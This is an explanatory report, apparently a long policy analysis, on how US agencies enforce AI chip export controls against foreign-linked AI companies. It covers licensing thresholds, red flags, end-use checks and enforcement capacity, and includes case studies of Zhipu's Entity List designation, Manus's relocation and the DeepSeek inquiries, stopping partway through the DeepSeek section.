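# How the US government monitors foreign-linked AI companies for export violations and national security threats

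## What US agencies can watch and what the law lets them do

US export controls on artificial intelligence determine who outside the country may obtain advanced chips and related technology, and on what terms. They are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a small agency in the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the EAR and decides on licences. In October 2022 BIS began restricting the chips used to train large AI models, chiefly to limit what Chinese companies could build for military use, and it has revised the restrictions repeatedly since.

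A foreign-linked AI company is an AI developer or computing provider with its base, owners, financing, suppliers or data centres at least partly outside the United States. It might be a laboratory in Beijing, a data centre operator in Malaysia or a Gulf firm with American partners. US officials enforcing export and security rules usually cannot enter its offices, and they learn much of what they know about it from the American firms that sell to it.

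Agencies may want to know where chips are, who is using them over a network, or what has happened to an AI model. The law developed around physical goods that cross borders, so it controls chips much more effectively than computing time or models.

### How the law follows a chip abroad

The EAR continue to apply to an item as it moves between countries and users. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) quotes the official phrase for this, "The law follows the goods". Sending a controlled chip out of the United States is an export. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and giving it to a new user or putting it to a new use within one foreign country is an in-country transfer. Any of these can require a US licence, whoever does it. A Singaporean reseller that ships servers containing controlled chips to Shenzhen needs US permission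 even if no American takes part in the sale.

Many foreign firms do not realise that US export law can apply to goods moved between or within other countries. In January 2026 BIS fined the German company Exyte $1.5 million over goods that had moved within China, from distributors to a customer, the chipmaker SMIC. Exyte's Chinese subsidiary had not understood that US law applied. Fisher-Owens, an export-control lawyer, told the risk-data company Kharon that a firm outside the United States may not think of reexports and in-country transfers as regulated at all.

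Most advanced AI chips raise a further problem because they are made abroad. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and other contractors, often in Asia, build them into servers. The foreign direct product rule brings such chips under American law. Under the rule's version for advanced computing, a foreign-made chip falls under the EAR if it is powerful enough to be on the control list and is either the "direct product" of certain US software or technology or made in a factory whose major equipment is such a product.

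The Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres, is designed with American technology and made on TSMC production lines that include American machines, so the EAR cover it on either ground. They apply at every stage even if the chip goes from Taiwan to a server plant to a data centre in Johor without entering the United States. They can also cover chips that no American company designed. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips, which the Chinese company Huawei designs, risked breaking US export controls, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier notes. The rule for advanced chips now applies to shipments anywhere in the world. A large rewrite of the regulations in November 2026 kept that scope, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

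Even large companies can misjudge where US jurisdiction ends. Applied Materials, a California maker of chipmaking machines, built some of its machines partly in the United States, finished them in South Korea and shipped them to SMIC. It reasoned that the work in Korea had "substantially transformed" the machines into foreign products, but that doctrine comes from tariff law and is not part of the EAR. The company settled with BIS for $252 million in February 2026.

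### Which chips need a licence

The control list gives advanced AI chips the number 3A090, and computers that contain them 4A090. The main test is a measure of computing power called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip handles. Chips generally work faster on shorter numbers, and the multiplication stops a manufacturer from looking better or worse by choosing a convenient format. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 989 × 16 = 15,824. On 8-bit numbers it manages about 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The higher result counts. (Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high, which depend on skipping zeros in the data. The regulations ignore those.)

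A data centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more is in the most tightly controlled class. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. Chips below the threshold can also fall into this class if their performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres, is high enough. Without this second test, a buyer could get round the threshold by wiring together many small, efficient chips.

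Thresholds encourage companies to design chips that fall just short of them. Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market, reaches about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the lower threshold of 2,400. BIS closed that gap in April 2025 by telling Nvidia directly that the H20 now needed a licence.

Whether a listed chip needs a licence depends on where it is going and who will own it. The restrictions cover China, the other countries under a US arms embargo, and further groups of countries that include most of the Gulf states. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has been in force since 19 November 2026 and extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Diversion means moving an item to an unauthorised user, use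 or country. American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter files reports.

Whether a sale needs a licence depends on who owns the buyer as well as where the buyer is. A sale to a German subsidiary needs one if its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, has its headquarters in China. Sales that need a licence can still be approved. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to sell some older AI chips to China case by case, where it used to presume refusal, on conditions that include independent testing in the United States and checks on the customer, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*.

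### Computing time and models

A chip has a serial number, ships with paperwork, and ends up in a rack where an inspector can look at it. But a Beijing company that rents computing time on a cluster in Malaysia receives no goods, and the data centre operator keeps the detailed records of who logged in and for how long. BIS long held that selling computing over a network was not in itself an export.

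In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the export control statute to cover remote access. Meanwhile, BIS has used hardware controls to restrict this access. Its November rule requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese-owned companies.

AI models are even further from what the law was written to cover. A foreign user can access a model through an API, sending requests to the provider's servers and receiving only the outputs. The user can also obtain the model's weights, a file of trained parameters that anyone who holds it can copy. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, set up a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and, according to the law firm Pillsbury, added controls on advanced model weights. The Trump administration announced in May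 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 BIS formally rescinded it and deleted the control-list entry for weights.

That leaves no entry specifically for AI models. Officials worried about a model have to rely on other laws, conditions attached to chip licences, or information AI companies choose to share.

### Who does what

BIS has separate units for licensing and enforcement. The licensing unit handled about 30,500 applications in 2025, and the departments of Defense, State and Energy review applications alongside it. The enforcement unit has criminal investigators, as well as analysts who vet the parties to licence applications and choose which foreign buyers to inspect. A separate BIS office polices technology from foreign adversaries in American supply chains. The head of BIS told Congress that this office was concentrating on cars, though BIS might later turn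 to other sectors (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*).

BIS can impose civil penalties itself, but only the Justice Department can bring a criminal case. Its prosecutors work with BIS agents, the FBI (which handles foreign espionage and technology theft), and Homeland Security Investigations (which pursues smuggling). Customs officers can hold suspect cargo at the port.

The Treasury runs financial sanctions, chairs the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies, and has lately moved into chip controls. In its press release for the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) It is odd for an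 agency to say this about its own rule, and it suggests that BIS no longer makes the main decisions on chips alone.

Intelligence agencies have no power to penalise an exporter. They supply reports and names, and outsiders see little of how much this contributes.

Congress passed the governing statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and sets the budget. Its committees can also demand information. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren invoked a statutory power to make the administration hand over material on its enforcement of chip controls. A later letter on BIS staffing from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cites the episode. Committees also rely on the press. The chairman opened a February 2026 hearing on enforcement with a Reuters story from the night before about smuggled Nvidia chips (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga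 Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026).

### What a seller has to know

Many export rules depend on what a company knows. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a company has knowledge of a fact if it is aware of the fact or aware that it is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness from warning signs the company ignored.

Suppose a server maker in Texas receives an order from a trading company in Manila for fifty servers, each with eight H100s. Shipping them to the Philippines requires no licence, provided that no Chinese company controls the buyer. But the buyer registered six weeks ago, and its website sells office furniture. The money comes from a Hong Kong firm not named in the paperwork, and the delivery address belongs to a freight forwarder. The servers draw about half a megawatt, and the buyer cannot name the building that will power them. The buyer also declines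 the sales manager's offer to send technicians to install them.

Under BIS guidance, "red flags" like these create a duty to inquire, even though they don't prove that the servers are going to China. If the seller asks and gets a data centre lease, an electricity contract and a sensible explanation for the Hong Kong payment, it can ship with some confidence. If it ships without asking and the servers turn up in Shenzhen, BIS can argue that the seller knew where they were going. Keeping the sales manager away from the payment records would not help, because the guidance tells exporters not to "self-blind".

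If the Manila buyer instead looks respectable and resells the servers a year later, the Texas company is probably safe. Avellar and Grunewald explain that chip designers and server makers are not liable for a resale unless they had knowledge that the reseller intended to divert the goods. The reseller has broken US law, but it is in Manila. BIS can fine it from Washington, and the Justice Department can indict its owners and seek their extradition. How effective either threat is depends on the country where the owners live.

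Ignorance is a weaker defence when a company sells directly to a buyer for whom it plainly needed a licence. Coastal PVA Technology, a small Californian manufacturer, sold brushes for cleaning semiconductors to SMIC after BIS had put SMIC on the Entity List. Anyone supplying controlled items to the foreign parties on this list needs a licence, which BIS usually refuses. The company paid more than $1.5 million, although a senior executive said it had not known about the prohibition. In criminal cases, however, prosecutors look for evidence of wilful or knowing misconduct.

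The invented signs resemble real ones. In August 2025 the Justice Department charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a California company, with exporting AI chips to China. They had founded it 20 days after BIS began to require licences for those chips. Prosecutors allege that the company named freight forwarders as the final recipients and took payments from Chinese firms that the paperwork did not list as receiving any goods. The company had also failed a BIS check on a shipment in Singapore.

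### From a signal to a penalty

Export filings are the richest routine source of leads for an inquiry. Before goods leave the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder electronically files their contents, value, destination and recipient. BIS, the Census Bureau and customs officers can all search these filings. Licence applications add the declared user and purpose. Leads also come from intelligence reports, cargo detentions, whistleblowers and companies that report their own mistakes.

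Export filings record only goods leaving the United States, so they miss a server with AI chips that ships from a plant in Taiwan to a warehouse in Malaysia, even though US law covers that shipment. BIS then has to rely on licence records, if a licence was required, and on what the seller knows.

Even the data BIS holds are hard to use. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes analysts sifting millions of shipping records with manual searches and spreadsheets. One analyst looked at transactions up to 12 months old, another went back five years, and none carried out a formal risk assessment. A senior official compared the work to "finding a needle in a haystack". The audit covers exports to Russia and Belarus, but BIS uses the same case management system for China.

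Once officials suspect a company, they can order it to preserve documents, issue an administrative subpoena for records, ask to interview staff and sometimes demand to copy its computers. Civil and criminal inquiries often run at the same time. These tools work on a firm with offices and assets in the United States, but Avellar and Grunewald think tracing chips through a foreign owner's books may be impractical without a formal agreement between the governments.

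US officials inspect foreign premises through end-use checks, visiting the recipient to confirm where an item is and how it is being used. An analyst in Washington picks the target, and BIS notifies the foreign government or the company. An export control officer, usually stationed at an embassy, makes the visit and recommends a rating. A check is rated "favourable" if the goods are there and in proper use, and "unfavourable" if there are signs of a violation, such as missing goods. It is rated "unverified" if the officer could not get in, find the company or determine what had happened to the item.

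An unfavourable rating should put the company on an internal watch list and open an investigative lead. An unverified rating should also put the company on the watch list, and may put it on the public Unverified List, a warning to exporters to take extra care.

These visits depend on the host government's consent. China in particular used to delay them, so BIS set a deadline in October 2022. Kurland (2024), then a senior enforcement official, told the Senate that a government has 60 days to make a check possible, after which BIS may place the company on the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, the company can end up on the Entity List. In 2023, BIS added 31 parties in China to the Unverified List because nobody had scheduled their checks in time. Listing a company penalizes the refusal but does not show BIS where the goods went.

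BIS can act without waiting for proof by writing privately to tell a company that a particular product, customer or use now requires a licence. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, because the company can no longer plead that it did not know. Applied Materials received one about SMIC in September 2020, three months before BIS added SMIC to the Entity List. BIS also used a letter to impose the Nvidia restriction of April 2025. These letters are fast and need no public rulemaking, but each binds only the company that receives it, so competitors may keep selling until they get their own.

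At the end of an inquiry, BIS may close the file, send a warning or impose a civil penalty. It may also issue a denial order, which bars a company from taking part in any transaction under the EAR, or add a foreign party to the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page lists a maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for a criminal violation. The civil maximum is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The $374,474 figure dates from January 2025 and still applies because the government skipped the usual inflation adjustment for 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*. BIS can also issue a temporary denial order for up to 180 days, without first hearing from the other side, to stop a violation that is under way or imminent.

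For expensive hardware, the maximum civil penalty is set by the second half of the formula, twice the value of the transaction. The Applied Materials settlement was the statutory maximum, which implies shipments worth about $126 million. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026), the official in charge of export enforcement, nonetheless told Congress that the penalties were too low to deter violations. He pointed out that the law on arms exports allows about $1.2 million per violation. That comparison supports his case mainly for small transactions, since twice the price of a single shipment of AI servers can easily exceed $1.2 million.

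Inspector General staff estimated that a case usually takes four to five years from opening to closing. Applied Materials settled more than five years after its letter. Nvidia has typically released a new generation of AI chips every year or two, so a penalty tends to come after the chips involved are no longer the most sought after.

### How much BIS can check

Congress gave BIS about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, according to the law firm Torres Trade Law. The administration has asked for $450 million for 2027. Kessler testified that $122 million of the 2026 money went to enforcement, up from the $87 million that Peters reported for 2025. The enforcement unit has 299 positions, not all of them for agents who can make arrests. The 2027 request would raise the total to 669, including 290 more agents, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly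 Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. Kessler, who was seeking more money, said that his staff had more cases and leads than they could handle, and the auditors' findings support his claim.

BIS is shortest of staff abroad. Kessler told a House subcommittee in June 2025 that it had 12 export control officers overseas (Axios, *BIS head defends budget hike request*, 2025). An amendment before the House Rules Committee (2026) puts the number at 11, with no officer assigned to dozens of countries. In July 2026 Kessler cited 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas and a goal of 65. Kessler's two counts may not cover exactly the same jobs, but the number has grown.

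The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, up from just over 1,400 in 60 countries the year before. Twelve export control officers made about 88% of the visits, or about 135 each, which leaves little time for each visit. All but 54 of the checks took place after the goods had shipped. The total counts a visit to see one laboratory instrument the same as a visit to a hall with thousands of chips.

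Few exports to China are checked after shipment. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports 642 post-shipment checks against 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, or about one check per 14,500 exports. This ratio makes coverage look thinner than it is, because the 9.3 million includes exports of every kind, most of them presumably of no interest to enforcement officials. A ratio based only on exports of controlled items would be fairer, but the audit does not give one.

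The handling of the 642 is harder to excuse. Ninety-nine were still open in the case system, and nobody had made the visit for 23 of those. The goods in those 23 cases were worth only $1.75 million in total, so this was not a lost shipment of AI servers. But half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year, and BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. In 13 cases, analysts had failed to put Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results on the watch list, so a later licence application from the same party might not have received extra scrutiny.

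The agency describes its results more favorably. Kessler told Congress that penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But a single case, a $95 million civil penalty against the design-software company Cadence, accounted for most of the $108 million in civil penalties for 2025. The 65 criminal convictions that BIS lists for the fiscal year include cases of gun smuggling to Mexico and aircraft parts for Venezuela. The same agents must divide their time between AI chips and everything else that the EAR cover.

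More staff would help with the visits but would do less for the records. The case system cannot alert a supervisor when a check is overdue, so someone has to open each file to find out. BIS told the auditors that it had no plans to add such alerts because it intends to replace the system.

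## Zhipu: an AI developer on the Entity List

BIS can add a foreign company to the Entity List without a visit abroad or a court case, which suits an agency so short of staff. It began publishing the list in 1997 to name buyers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programmes, and it can now list companies for almost any threat to national security or foreign policy. In January 2025 it added Zhipu, a Beijing company, now called Z.ai, that develops large language models. Zhipu's main product is software it writes itself, so a ban on supplying the company affects its work only indirectly.

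### How a listing works

To list a company, the government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has acted, or poses a significant risk of acting, against US national security or foreign policy interests. This standard is much lower than the one for a criminal conviction. The company need not have broken any export rule. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025), the activity that worries officials need not involve American goods.

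The End-User Review Committee decides which companies go on the Entity List. The Commerce Department chairs it, the departments of State, Defense and Energy have seats, and the Treasury joins where appropriate. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member agency can propose adding a company, and the committee votes within 30 days unless all the members agree to wait. The committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. An agency that loses a vote can take the matter to two more senior interagency bodies and finally to the President. One agency can therefore keep a company on the list unless another escalates the matter. The company gets no hearing before it is listed. It can later request removal in writing, but it cannot appeal the decision on that request.

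Each entry on the Entity List has its own licence requirement, and Zhipu's is of the strictest common type. A supplier needs a licence for every item subject to the EAR, not just AI chips, and BIS presumes that it will refuse the application. A Californian shop would need a licence to ship Zhipu an office laptop, or to ship one to another buyer if Zhipu were the purchasing agent or freight forwarder.

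The item must still be subject to the EAR. For some listed companies, BIS adds a footnote that extends the foreign direct product rule to more foreign-made goods. Zhipu's entries have no such footnote, so if the ordinary rules don't cover a foreign-made product, selling it to Zhipu doesn't make it subject to the EAR.

Being on the Entity List does not freeze a company's assets. Treasury does that through a separate list, the Specially Designated Nationals list, which bars Americans from nearly all dealings with the people and companies on it. Americans may still buy from a company on the Entity List, and BIS has no authority over imports. Banks may wire money to the company if the payment has no connection to an unlawful export. But BIS treats any transaction with a listed company as a red flag and advises caution.

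An American can therefore download a Zhipu model, or pay to use one through the company's API, without breaking the Entity List rules. But releasing source code or technology that is subject to the EAR to a listed company may require a licence, even if nothing physical is shipped. On a plain reading, that could include a US-based engineer pasting an employer's unpublished code into a chat window on Zhipu's servers, which BIS would have almost no way of detecting.

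### The January 2025 listing

The notice in the Federal Register (2025) took effect on 16 January 2025, four days before the change of administration. It covers eleven Chinese companies, ten of them connected with Zhipu. The main one is Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, which BIS also identifies as Zhipu AI and Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology. Five more are in Beijing, and there is one each in Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Two of the Beijing companies share a room, number 801, in the building where the parent has its offices. (The eleventh company on the notice has nothing to do with language models. It works on lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips.)

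BIS gave the same one-sentence explanation for all ten entities, writing that they advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". It named no contract, military unit or product, and it did not accuse Zhipu of smuggling chips. The committee must have had specific facts to meet the legal standard, but it did not publish them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Zhipu had sold a system to the Chinese army or only done research that the army might find useful.

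Zhipu objected strongly the same week. It argued that the listing "will not materially affect our business" because the company had mastered every stage of building a large model (translation published by Geopolitechs, 2025). It also said on WeChat that the decision lacked a "factual basis", The Edge Malaysia reported. A company in Zhipu's position would probably make these statements whether or not they were true, so its later record is better evidence.

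### What Zhipu has done since

Zhipu has kept releasing models. In mid-2025 it published GLM-4.5, an open-weight model with 355 billion parameters. That July, a consultancy working on Zhipu's stock market listing ranked the model third in the world across twelve benchmark tests. GLM-4.6 followed in September. By June 2026, GLM-5.2 led the rankings of open-weight models, according to *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* (James, 2026). GLM-5.3-Flash, which handles images as well as text, came out that August.

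Zhipu's revenue also grew, to 190.9 million yuan (about $27 million) in the first half of 2025, according to the draft prospectus on HKEXnews, the Hong Kong exchange's disclosure site. That was more than four times the figure for the first half of 2024, and Zhipu was on the Entity List for nearly all of the 2025 period. The growth does not show that being on the list was harmless, because the list restricts what Zhipu can buy but not its sales. Zhipu also installs many of its models on customers' own hardware. A Chinese bank that is not on the Entity List and runs a Zhipu model in its own data centre buys the chips itself, subject only to the controls on China as a whole.

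Zhipu could not freely buy the best American chips even before it was listed, because sending an H100 to any company in China already required a licence that BIS was very likely to refuse. The listing made a difference for weaker chips. Between January and April 2025, an exporter in the United States could send Nvidia's H20 to most Chinese companies without a licence, but not to Zhipu. That difference disappeared when BIS restricted the H20 for everyone in China. It may have returned when case-by-case reviews began in January 2026, because Zhipu's entries still have their own presumption of denial. If the listing limits Zhipu's access to American chips today, it is probably through that presumption.

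The company has meanwhile advertised its use of Chinese hardware. James reports that GLM-5.2 runs on Huawei chips. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) lists GLM-Image, Zhipu's image generator, among models trained on Chinese chips. Z.ai made a narrower claim about GLM-5.3-Flash, telling Yicai Global that Chinese chips handled all users' requests during the test period (*Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha*, 2026). Answering requests is much less demanding than training a large model, and a company can train a model on Nvidia chips and then serve it on other chips. None of these statements covers all the chips Zhipu has used, and US officials cannot inspect its hardware in Beijing.

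Chinese AI developers had reason to move to domestic chips with or without a listing, because the chip controls apply to all of them. Shen describes a growing number of Chinese laboratories moving the early phases of training onto domestic chips, and the survey also covers DeepSeek, which is not on the published Entity List. The listing may have made Zhipu turn to Huawei sooner, but the public evidence does not show whether it did.

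BIS's warning about using Huawei's Ascend chips is less of a deterrent to Zhipu, which BIS has already put on the Entity List. To increase the pressure, the government would have to issue a denial order or impose Treasury sanctions.

Being on the Entity List does not seem to have put investors off. Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 at HK$116.20 each, valuing the company at $6.7 billion, according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). The sale raised about HK$4.35 billion, more than two-thirds of which eleven large investors had committed in advance, according to Conventus Law. Six months later Zhipu sought roughly $4 billion more, at a minimum of HK$1,588 a share, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026). That minimum was more than thirteen times the January price.

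Separate Treasury rules cover American investment. Since January 2025, they have banned some American investments in Chinese companies working on AI, advanced chips or quantum technology, and required investors to report others. Congress put the programme into statute that December. For most AI developers, the restrictions depend on how much computation was used to train a model. Under the Treasury's original rules, American investors had to notify the government if training took more than 10^23 operations, and were barred from investing if it took more than 10^25. Models for military use or mass surveillance faced tighter limits.

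The Entity List does have a financial effect here. If a Chinese AI developer is on it, the Treasury forbids investments that Americans would otherwise only have to report. But the rules exempt shares that already trade on a stock exchange. Americans can therefore buy Zhipu's shares on the Hong Kong market in 2026, though an American venture fund could not have bought a private stake in the company in 2025. Going public reopened a source of money that Zhipu's addition to the Entity List in January 2025 had helped to close. It also required Zhipu to publish accounts and describe its customers, and US analysts can probably learn more from these disclosures than they were learning from American suppliers that had stopped selling to it.

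Reuters reported in November 2026 that Zhipu's next flagship model was late. A chip shortage could have caused the delay, but so could a failed training run or a decision to build a more ambitious model. Even if chips were the cause, the restrictions on China as a whole would explain most of the shortage. Attributing the delay to Zhipu's place on the Entity List would require evidence that the listing stopped a particular purchase. The listing also does little to prevent distillation, which critics allege Zhipu has used, because a company can collect another model's outputs without importing anything.

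### The subsidiary problem

BIS named ten Zhipu companies because a listing covers a company's branches, which are legally part of it, but not subsidiaries with their own legal identity. All ten are in mainland China. eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China's 'AI Tigers' With Hong Kong IPO* mentions offices in Britain, Singapore, Malaysia and the Middle East. If Zhipu incorporated any of these separately, the listing does not automatically cover it.

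A listed company can exploit this by setting up a new firm and ordering through it. The new firm breaks the law if it acts as a front, but BIS has to find it first. In September 2025, BIS tried to close the gap with *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), usually known as the affiliates rule. It extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies hold at least 50%, directly or through other companies. The stakes of several listed owners count together, so holdings of 35% and 15% are enough.

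BIS copied the 50% threshold from the Treasury, which has long used it for sanctions. The consequences under BIS's rule are milder, since it only requires a licence, whereas the Treasury freezes assets. Today a seller can start by checking a customer's name against a published list. Under the affiliates rule that list would no longer be complete, so the seller would have to work out who owns the customer. A seller that honestly didn't know could still face civil penalties. If it could not establish the ownership percentage, it would have to resolve the doubt, find a licence exception or apply for a licence.

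In a hypothetical example, Zhipu's listed parent owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 50% of a firm in Malaysia. The Malaysian firm orders ordinary office servers, with no AI chips, from a seller in Texas. The listing does not currently require the seller to get a licence, provided that the Malaysian firm is a separate company and is not buying for Zhipu.

Under the affiliates rule, the Singapore company would face the same restrictions as Zhipu because Zhipu owns more than half of it. The Malaysian firm would also face them because the Singapore company, itself restricted, owns half of it. Zhipu's economic share of the Malaysian firm is only 30% (0.6 × 0.5), but the rule applies the 50% test at each link in the chain instead of multiplying the percentages. If the Singapore company reduced its stake to 49%, and no other listed company had a share, the automatic restriction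 would no longer apply to the Malaysian firm. The seller would still need to investigate the large minority stake as a red flag.

If the servers contained H100s, the affiliates rule would hardly matter, because the chip controls already depend on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. The gap is mostly in less advanced equipment and software. BIS expected the change to its Entity List rules to add about 170 licence applications a year. That is few for a rule covering an unknown number of companies, and BIS may have assumed that most sellers would decline the sales rather than apply.

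The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China. Shortly before the year was up, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), China's commerce ministry announced a matching step on 9 November 2026. It extended its own suspension of export controls against 16 American organisations by two months, under an understanding from the latest round of trade talks.

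As of early December 2026, the affiliates rule remains in the regulations but has no effect. It will take effect again in January unless BIS acts again. BIS argued in 2025 that the old approach did not adequately protect national security, and it has not withdrawn that argument. But the timing now depends on trade negotiations, and exporters cannot tell whether to start tracing their customers' owners.

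### Manus and the question of what makes a company Chinese

Ownership tests are harder to apply to a company that moves. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025, a few months after launching Manus, the start-up recast itself as a Singapore business and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought the company that December for more than $2 billion.

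BIS has not put Manus on the Entity List, and there is no public sign that listed companies own half of it, so the affiliates rule would not cover it either. The chip controls depend on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. While Manus ran its business from Beijing and Wuhan, it would have counted as Chinese under that test. After moving to Singapore it could argue that it was Singaporean, and under Meta it had an American ultimate parent. Its classification could have changed twice in about six months, with the same founders and much the same product.

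Under the Treasury's investment rules, a firm with its headquarters in Singapore can still count as Chinese if Chinese citizens or companies hold at least half of its shares, votes or board power. The company must also be developing the kind of AI that the rules cover. Manus could argue that it was not, because it built its agent largely on models from other developers. In spring 2025 the Californian venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus. In May, Semafor reported that the Treasury was asking questions about the deal, although Benchmark's lawyers had concluded that the rules did not apply to a company that trained no large model of its own.

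Meta's purchase was easier to defend because the investment rules allow an American company to buy out all the Chinese owners of a business if the business no longer counts as Chinese afterwards. When it announced the deal, Meta said that no Chinese ownership would remain. It also maintained that the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

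The Chinese government stopped Meta's purchase of Manus instead. Officials opened an inquiry soon after the announcement, and in spring 2026 they ordered Meta to undo the purchase on national security grounds. They evidently did not accept that moving to Singapore had put Manus outside their authority. Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026) reported that by June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back. By September, Manus was independent again under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

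Manus's status is now less clear to American suppliers than it was under Meta. Without an American owner, Manus no longer qualifies for the exemption from the November licence requirement on advanced chips sent to Singapore. Renting the chips is more complicated. According to Morrison Foerster, the new data centre rule covers computing for customers that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's, in China. A data centre operator that accepts Singapore as Manus's real headquarters need not treat it as such a customer, unless the buyback has made a Chinese company its ultimate parent.

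## DeepSeek: a developer investigated but not listed

Four days after Zhipu's listing took effect, DeepSeek, a rival developer in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that drew worldwide attention. US officials have since accused DeepSeek of helping the Chinese military, buying banned chips and training a model on Nvidia's best hardware. They have said far less in public about Zhipu. Yet as of early December 2026, BIS has not added DeepSeek to the Entity List, and American prosecutors have announced no charges against it.

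DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm, and Liang Wenfeng heads both. CyberScoop reported that High-Flyer put at least $420 million into DeepSeek and gave it access to a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The A100 is one generation older than the H100, and exporters could ship it to China without a licence until autumn 2022. High-Flyer could therefore have bought these chips legally, which complicates later arguments about DeepSeek's hardware.

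### The first inquiries

R1 alarmed Washington partly because it seemed cheap. DeepSeek had built it on an earlier model, V3, which it said had cost under $6 million to train. Either the company was remarkably efficient or it had more hardware than it admitted. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told CNBC, without offering evidence, that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s.

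In late January 2025, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was looking into whether DeepSeek had used chips that could not legally be shipped to China. Bloomberg reported that White House and FBI officials were asking whether DeepSeek had bought them through intermediaries in Singapore. Both stories relied on unnamed sources. Howard Lutnick, then the nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that DeepSeek had found ways around the export controls, but did not say what he based this on. Nvidia said DeepSeek's computing had complied fully with the rules.

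Investigators could ask Nvidia and its distributors for sales records and read the considerable amount DeepSeek had published about itself.

### What the training figures can show

In its technical report on V3, released in December 2024, DeepSeek stated that it had trained the model on 2,048 H800 chips in about 2.79 million chip-hours. Nvidia's internal records contain the same total, according to a letter to Lutnick from the House Select Committee on China (2026), a congressional committee on competition with Beijing. The length and cost of the training follow from it:

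2,788,000 chip-hours ÷ 2,048 chips ≈ 1,361 hours, or about 57 days

2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

The $5.6 million figure is based on an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, so it is an estimate of what the run would have cost on rented chips, not an amount DeepSeek paid.

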